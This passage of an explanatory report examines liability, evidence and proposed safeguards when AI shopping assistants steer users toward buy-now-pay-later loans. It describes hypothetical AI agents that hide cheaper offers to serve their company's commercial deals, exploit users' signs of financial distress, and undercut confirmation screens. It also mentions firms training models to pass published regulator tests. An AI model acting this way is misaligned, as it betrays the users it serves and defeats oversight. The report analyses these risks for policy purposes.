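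Regulators could instead hold the lender responsible for the assistant. The law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie considers a dispute over an instalment plan in which an agent enrolled someone. It expects New York's financial regulator to pursue the licensed lender or another regulated company behind the product, because those are the companies the regulator can reach. The firm says the regulator might also expect the lender to make sure that disclosures get to the customer even when an agent stands in between. These are predictions, and the regulator has proposed no such rule.

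The problem gets worse when more companies are involved. One may train the model, another host it and a third build the shopping app, while the user's instructions also affect the result. UK Finance (2025), the trade body for British banks, calls liability a key area of uncertainty and notes that an error by one agent can spread to others. For Leah, the simplest rule would be to make the company that provides her assistant liable to her first, and let it then recover the money from its suppliers.

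### Intent, evidence and logs

Most consumer law doesn't require proof that a company meant to mislead. Intent or knowledge still matters for fraud, some higher awards of damages, and the EU rule against knowingly exploiting a customer's misfortune. It is unclear what a platform "knows" about Leah, because her message about payday was in the system when the assistant wrote its reply, but no employee read it.

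Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades. It looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. That approach works for a program that always does the same thing in the same circumstances. No programmer wrote the replies to Leah or could have predicted them exactly, so an investigator would look at what the company asked the model to achieve. The system prompt, the training targets and the commission contract are better evidence of that than the conversation.

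Leah's transcript alone is weak evidence of bias. Suppose an unbiased assistant fails to mention waiting until payday in 40% of conversations like hers, and one that favours borrowing fails to mention it in 80%. One transcript without the suggestion would only double the odds that the assistant is biased. Ten randomly chosen transcripts, all without it, would multiply the odds by about 1,000. An investigator therefore needs conversations from many users, chosen at random because people who complain aren't typical.

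The platform holds those conversations. The lender has the application and the result of its check, and the shop has the order. Leah may have her chat history or a screenshot. UK and EU data-protection law lets her ask for a copy of her personal data, which should include what she typed, but she probably couldn't get the system prompt or the commission contract that way.

It is also unclear whether anyone has to keep a record of the conversation. The EU's logging rules for high-risk AI won't cover a sales assistant. New York's proposed record-keeping rules cover a lender's advertising and loan applications, but another company's chatbot replies may not count as either. Ashurst Perkins Coie advises firms to extend their audit trails, which the regulator already expects, to decisions involving a customer's AI agent. Even if a lender does so, its records may show only that Leah applied. Genasci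 Smith and colleagues note that an agent currently presents the credentials its user gave it, so it looks like the user to the company at the other end.

Moffatt won partly because he had a screenshot. Air Canada also offered no evidence about what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers assumed that such evidence wouldn't have helped the airline. A court might treat missing logs the same way if Leah brings a claim against the platform, but if she brings it against the lender, the lender can truthfully answer that it never had the conversation.

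Re-running the conversation may not settle the matter either, because the platform would need the same version of the model, the same instructions and whatever the assistant remembered about Leah. Mills warns that accountability is harder to trace when models change over time and firms depend on outside AI agents.

### Does the assistant owe its user loyalty?

If a human shopper working for Leah had taken a secret payment from a lender, the old and simple rules of agency law would apply. *AI agent agency*, a paper on how far this law fits AI, sets out the usual elements. A principal asks an agent to act for them, the agent agrees, and the principal keeps a right of control. The agent then owes the principal loyalty, obedience, care and candour.

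In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) call the equivalent difficulty with software the "agentic loyalty problem". In their example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it for $425 and for $450, but pays $450 because its company has a deal with that seller. The user never learns about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

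Agency law doesn't automatically give an AI agent's user the same protection. As Genasci Smith and colleagues explain, the law treats software as a tool, so the assistant itself can't owe Leah anything. Courts are also unlikely to treat the platform as her agent, because she doesn't directly control it. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore see agency law as a template for a duty that legislators or regulators would have to impose on the companies that develop and deploy the agent.

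A recent British case suggests how a court might approach the question without new legislation. In *Johnson v FirstRand* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers, and took commission from the lenders, owed those customers no duty of loyalty, since the dealers were plainly trying to sell cars. One buyer still won his claim against his lender on the separate ground that their relationship was unfair, partly because of a large commission he hadn't known about.

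If Leah's platform advertises a personal assistant that works for her, it is in a worse legal position than the dealers, because she has more reason to expect loyalty from it than from someone selling her a car. If a court agreed that the platform owed her loyalty, she might be able to claim the commission and perhaps cancel the loan. The platform would probably deny this duty in its terms of service, and no court has yet settled whether that would be enough to defeat her claim.

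In *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, Lee writes that many people in the field find agency law intuitive and useful, while many others are sceptical. *AI Agents are not ready*, a sceptical paper on US agency law, argues that AI agents can't fulfil the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and that agency law assumes two parties, whereas an AI agent has several companies behind it.

Kolt (2026) finds agency law useful for identifying what can go wrong, including agents that know more than their users and have wide discretion. People normally keep agents honest by paying them well, watching them and suing them, but Kolt doubts these methods will work when software makes decisions that nobody can interpret, very fast and on a huge scale. Leah couldn't have monitored the assistant, because she never saw the coats and payment options it left out.

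Desai (2026), who is more optimistic about engineering, argues that modern software design can address several of these concerns, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines a human agent. He points in particular to the division between a client that makes requests and a server that answers them. His argument is persuasive for unauthorised borrowing, because a lender's server could refuse every loan request that lacks a fresh confirmation from the customer, and no agent could get past that check by argument. But the check would not have helped Leah, because she would have confirmed the loan.

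## Which further safeguards have been proposed, and would they work?

Campaigners, regulators and researchers have proposed safeguards for almost every stage of an AI-mediated credit offer. The evidence is strongest for slowing people down before they borrow and for showing costs in a form they can compare, and much weaker for telling people who pays the assistant. Most of the trials used ordinary checkout pages and imaginary purchases, and none of those described here tested a safeguard on a chatbot selling a real loan.

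### Telling people who pays the assistant

Under this rule, Leah's assistant would have to write something like "the lender pays us 6 if you take this loan" before recommending it. General rules on honest selling probably already require that, and New York's regulator is asking firms about such payments. But people may not use the information well.

In 2002 the US housing department proposed that mortgage brokers disclose what lenders paid them for arranging loans at higher interest rates. Lacko and Pappalardo (2004), in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, tested the idea on more than 500 recent mortgage customers. Some compared a broker's loan with a direct lender's loan that cost the same. At least 95% of those who weren't shown the disclosure saw that the costs were equal, but 40% to 50% of those who were shown it thought one loan was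 cheaper, and most of those picked the direct lender's, according to the FTC, whose economists ran the study.

People seem to have mistaken the broker's pay for an extra charge. The direct lender also made money from its loan, but it had no broker's fee to disclose. A disclosure rule that covered only commissions could therefore push people from an assistant that compares ten lenders towards a lender's own chatbot.

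In the chatbot experiments, by contrast, Greubel and colleagues' participants barely reacted when told of the bank's bonus, and the labels that Salvi and colleagues put on sponsored books made little difference. One possible reason is that people overreact to a number but ignore a general notice. The mortgage disclosure put a dollar figure next to the prices, while the chatbot disclosures gave no figure.

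Disclosure can also make the advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers who were paid more for high guesses exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. A language model has no conscience, but disclosure could have the same effect on the managers who write its instructions.

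The FTC study concluded that it would be better to help people compare what loans cost. *Navigating the Disclosure Trade-off* (Sheth, Hayes and colleagues, 2026), an FCA experiment with 14,766 people, supports this. A £300 loan at 60% APR costs about £24 over three months, while one at 30% APR costs about £45 over a year. When participants saw only the APRs and lengths of loans like these, 17% identified the cheaper one. Adding the total repayable raised that share by 53 percentage points. A sentence explaining that the length of a loan affects its cost made no clear difference.

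Sheth and colleagues also tried showing the APR for one loan and amounts in pounds for the other. In the easiest comparison, this cut correct answers by 40 points. An assistant could do the same in conversation without writing anything false, so a rule requiring it to give the same types of figures for every option looks worthwhile, and would be easy to check. But it wouldn't have helped Leah, who would have seen a total of 240 for both the card and the plan.

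### A pause before the loan

The UK advice charity Citizens Advice wants pop-ups that shoppers must click through before they borrow. The consumer group Which? wants checkout steps that make sure people understand they are taking on debt. To apply either safeguard in a chat, the AI assistant would have to stop and hand the shopper over to a separate screen, ideally the lender's.

Citizens Advice commissioned a trial of three checkout designs and reported it in *Buy Now Pay Later* (2022). *Buy Now, Spend More, Pay Later* (Jose, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Central Bank of Ireland, tested a box about late fees and debt collectors. *Regulation of Buy-Now, Pay-Later* (So, 2024) describes four smaller studies at the University of Southampton, one of which compared a plain disclosure with a warning.

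| Trial | People | What shoppers saw | Effect on choosing BNPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens Advice | 2,000 | Pop-up, repeated information box, no express checkout, plainer branding | Fell from 26% to 17% |
| Jose and colleagues | 3,001, of whom about 1,200 were in this comparison | Risk box at each checkout | No significant change |
| So | 330 | Disclosure or warning at checkout | Fell with both, by an unstated amount |

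The first two results conflict less than they seem to. Jose and colleagues' groups were too small to detect a change of less than about 16 points, so the study could easily have missed a fall of nine points. Their box did improve people's understanding of the risks by 10%.

Citizens Advice's nine-point fall came from a package that included pop-ups, a slower checkout and duller branding. The pop-ups alone improved understanding without necessarily reducing use, so the other changes may account for much of the fall. A chatbot's friendly tone works a bit like playful branding, so the equivalent change would be for the assistant to drop its chatty voice whenever credit comes up. Nobody seems to have tested this.

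A safeguard that changes what people do today may still not reduce their debts. In *Do Nudges Reduce Borrowing and Consumer Confusion in the Credit Card Market?*, Adams, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues (2022) tested changes to statements, letters and emails on 183,441 UK cardholders and found no effect on long-run card debt.

It is also unclear whether the shoppers who back out are the ones who would be better off without the loan. The 9% who gave up BNPL may have included some who needed the coat and could easily have afforded the payments. A pause leaves those shoppers worse off and loses the shop a sale.

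A separate confirmation is most useful for preventing unintended borrowing. In a poll for Citizens Advice, 28% of BNPL users had used it without realising. People also seem to want limits on what AI can do with credit. In a PYMNTS survey, as summarised in *AI-Driven Pay Later* on the marketing site Agile Brand Guide, 53% of US adults thought it very or extremely important that an AI choosing how they pay doesn't open a new loan or credit line.

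A confirmation screen is less effective against persuasion, and the assistant could undermine it by writing "just tap yes on the next screen". Any rule requiring such a screen would have to stop the assistant from sending messages while the user reads it.

### Never mentioning credit first

Sweden has had a version of this rule for online checkouts since July 2020. A payment method that involves credit can't be listed first or preselected if the shopper could pay without borrowing. In a chat, the assistant would have to mention the full price and the option to pay it without borrowing before any instalments.

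Jose and colleagues' experiment suggests that the timing of the first mention matters. They told one group at the start that BNPL would be available from the third purchase onwards. Everyone had to pay for the first two purchases by debit card, but this group spent 3.1% more on them than people who hadn't heard about BNPL. This is a good reason to be wary of Block's idea of showing plans while people are still choosing what to buy.

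But an assistant can follow a rule about order and still defeat its purpose. For example, "You can pay 240 by card, or just 60 today!" mentions the card first but makes paying 60 sound more appealing. The rule would also need an exception for people who ask about credit, and a remark like Leah's "240 is a lot" might trigger it.

Sweden's experience doesn't show whether the rule works. Jose and colleagues cite a 2022 report that puts BNPL at 25% of the country's online shopping, so the rule hasn't made BNPL rare, though the share might have been higher without it.

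### A duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues want legislators or regulators to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies behind AI agents. A loyal assistant would recommend what suits the user, even if that meant buying a cheaper coat or waiting until Friday. The potential benefit is large, since Greubel and colleagues' chatbot clearly improved people's choices when it promoted the better fund.

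Deciding what loyalty requires is difficult. Leah wanted a coat, could afford this one and paid no interest. One loyal adviser might have told her to buy it and another to wait, and a court would struggle to call either disloyal.

A narrower rule would bar a company from earning more when its user borrows. This would remove the most obvious motive for steering users toward debt, and an investigator could check compliance by reading contracts instead of judging thousands of replies. But it would reduce the income of free assistants, and it wouldn't prevent a platform from charging more for advertising when credit raises sales.

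Telling the model to be loyal isn't enough in either case, since that instruction backfired with GPT-5.1 in Wu and colleagues' flight tests.

### Limits on using signs of distress

The National Consumer Law Center asked New York to stop BNPL lenders from selling or sharing customers' data for targeted marketing, and from using it in ways customers wouldn't expect. The obvious extension to AI assistants is a ban on offering credit in response to signs of distress.

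Knowing that a shopper is in distress is commercially useful. Which? found that missing a bill or credit repayment raised the odds of using BNPL by 38%, and that a major life event, such as redundancy or a new baby, raised them by 35%, as NEN's *Which? calls for stronger safeguards to warn shoppers* reports. If a shop trains a model to get customers to accept payment plans, the model could learn this pattern without anyone programming it in.

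A complete ban on using such information would backfire, because a lender needs to know that a customer has lost their job. The rule would have to let an assistant use the information to protect the user but not to promote credit. If a user said "I'm broke until Friday", the assistant could warn them or leave credit out of the conversation, but it could not suggest a loan. This would disadvantage people who are short of money for a few days and would repay easily, since they are among those whom interest-free credit helps most, although they could still ask for it.

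Regulators could check compliance by running the same conversation with and without a sentence in which the user says they are broke. If the assistant offered credit in 25% of conversations with the sentence and 20% without it, about 1,100 runs of each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Software can run that many conversations in an afternoon, though it would be a large project for human mystery shoppers.

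### Testing assistants and keeping the conversations

The same method works for other kinds of vulnerability. A regulator could simulate customers who have debts, were recently bereaved or don't understand interest, and measure what the assistant sells them. The CMA already expects businesses to test their agents, but a standard test would let it compare agents from different businesses.

A test that uses simulated customers would be hard to specify precisely. When Maier and colleagues repeated Wu and colleagues' experiments, they ran into three hidden implementation errors that the original paper's description hadn't ruled out. A regulator would therefore have to specify its test in code. If it published the whole test, companies could train their models to pass, so it would need to keep some of the customers secret and change them often. Simulated customers may also give in more or less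 easily than real ones, which makes the test better at comparing assistants than at predicting harm.

Real conversations would fill that gap if platforms kept them. New York's draft rules would make lenders keep advertisements for seven years, and a regulator could extend this requirement to the conversations of any assistant that arranges credit. Storage would be cheap because a million conversations a day, at about 12 kilobytes each, come to roughly 30 terabytes over seven years.

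The main drawback of archiving conversations is the risk to privacy. The archive would contain people's accounts of their debts, illnesses and divorces, which hackers or the platform's own marketing team could misuse. Keeping only a random sample and every conversation that ended in a loan would reduce the risk and still let supervisors look for bias.

### A shared record of loans

A shared record that lenders updated and checked in real time would show each of them what a customer already owed the others. It might also help borrowers keep track of their debts. In Jose and colleagues' experiment, about 24% of people who had to use BNPL for their first three purchases could correctly recall what they still owed, compared with 75% of those who had paid by debit card. The comparison is a little unfair, since the debit card group had much less to remember.

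The National Consumer Law Center suggests that New York could create a separate database. It opposes compulsory reporting to the three big credit bureaus, partly because their standard format doesn't count a payment as late until it is 30 days overdue. On a pay-in-four loan, someone who misses the payment due on day 14 would first appear as late on day 44, two days after the final payment was due. Klarna and Afterpay have also withheld data, saying that reporting could lower the credit scores of customers who repay on time.

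A database also has to cover small loans, and lenders have to consult it. Ireland has a central credit register, but as of 2025 lenders didn't have to check it for loans under €500, and most Irish BNPL purchases are below that amount.

The checks would be affordable. The average loan is £67, and the FCA estimates that each enquiry would cost 22p. At that rate, checking every UK loan would cost about £570 million over ten years, £380 million more than the FCA expects lenders to spend. A shared record would limit loan stacking, but it wouldn't have stopped Leah's first loan. It would also be a list of people who like to borrow, so it would need a strict ban on using it for marketing.

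### An agent on the borrower's side

People could also use their own AI agent to compare loans or argue against them. In tests by Maier and colleagues, a short instruction from the user almost eliminated sponsored flight recommendations. But they make an exception for harmful products such as payday loans, where they say neither teaching users better prompts nor comparison sites would help. The people most in need of protection would need an agent that acted in their interest by default.

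Such an agent could also help after the purchase. The AFM, which regulates Dutch financial markets, ran a trial with the lender Riverty on 34,365 customers of an online fashion shop. AFM's *Helping customers pay their BNPL bill on time* reports that a text message the day before the due date cut the share of customers charged late fees by at least a fifth, though at least one in eight still paid one. In a second trial, the lender in3 gave customers more time and an extra reminder. Fewer of them were passed to debt collectors, but just as many still owed money two months later, according to AFM's *Adjustments to the customer journey help BNPL customers avoid debt collection fees* (2025).

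This agent has no obvious source of funding. An average US user takes 6.3 pay-in-four loans a year from a given lender, and about 4.1% of loans incur a late fee of around $8. Avoiding every late fee would save that person about $2 a year, which wouldn't cover a subscription. Heavy users and people with expensive loans would save more, but they are the least able to pay in advance. Funding the agent through commissions from lenders would bring back the original conflict of interest.

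A bank could provide the agent for free, and some already send helpful messages. BusinessThink's *How a bank text message reduces high-cost credit card transactions* describes a message that arrived just after an expensive card transaction and made customers 1.2% more likely to repay it in full that day. But a bank that sells credit cards has its own reasons to warn people off BNPL. Public money or a levy on lenders would avoid such conflicts of interest, and Mills has recommended a public-interest AI service in the UK. People would still have to choose it over the assistant they already use.

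### The case against new rules

Opponents of new rules can point out that the harm from interest-free credit looks modest. Chan and colleagues found no consistent evidence that it causes wider debt problems, and safeguards that make it harder to get could push people towards more expensive borrowing. Jose and colleagues put interest rates in Ireland at 13.8% to 22.9% for credit cards and 23% or more for moneylenders, so a shopper who abandons an interest-free plan and puts the purchase on a credit card may well end up poorer.

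More rules can also lead people to read less. Fairer Finance (2023) argues that full traditional credit disclosures would overload BNPL customers, though it also thinks lenders tell them too little. An assistant that had to recite three warnings whenever someone mentioned instalments would be tiresome, and its provider might stop it from discussing credit at all. Users would then lose a tool that can explain a loan better than most checkout pages can.

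The FCA argues that broad duties already cover bad conduct and adapt better than detailed rules. But Relja, Zhao and Ward, in *FCA Consultation CP26/15 Response*, call the Consumer Duty "necessary but not sufficient" and want firmer limits on financial promotions, because people misunderstand credit even when the disclosures are clear. The FCA's argument is strongest for a lender's own chatbot, where a new rule would often repeat an existing duty. It is weaker for a general assistant, because the FCA doesn't regulate companies that only introduce people to interest-free plans.
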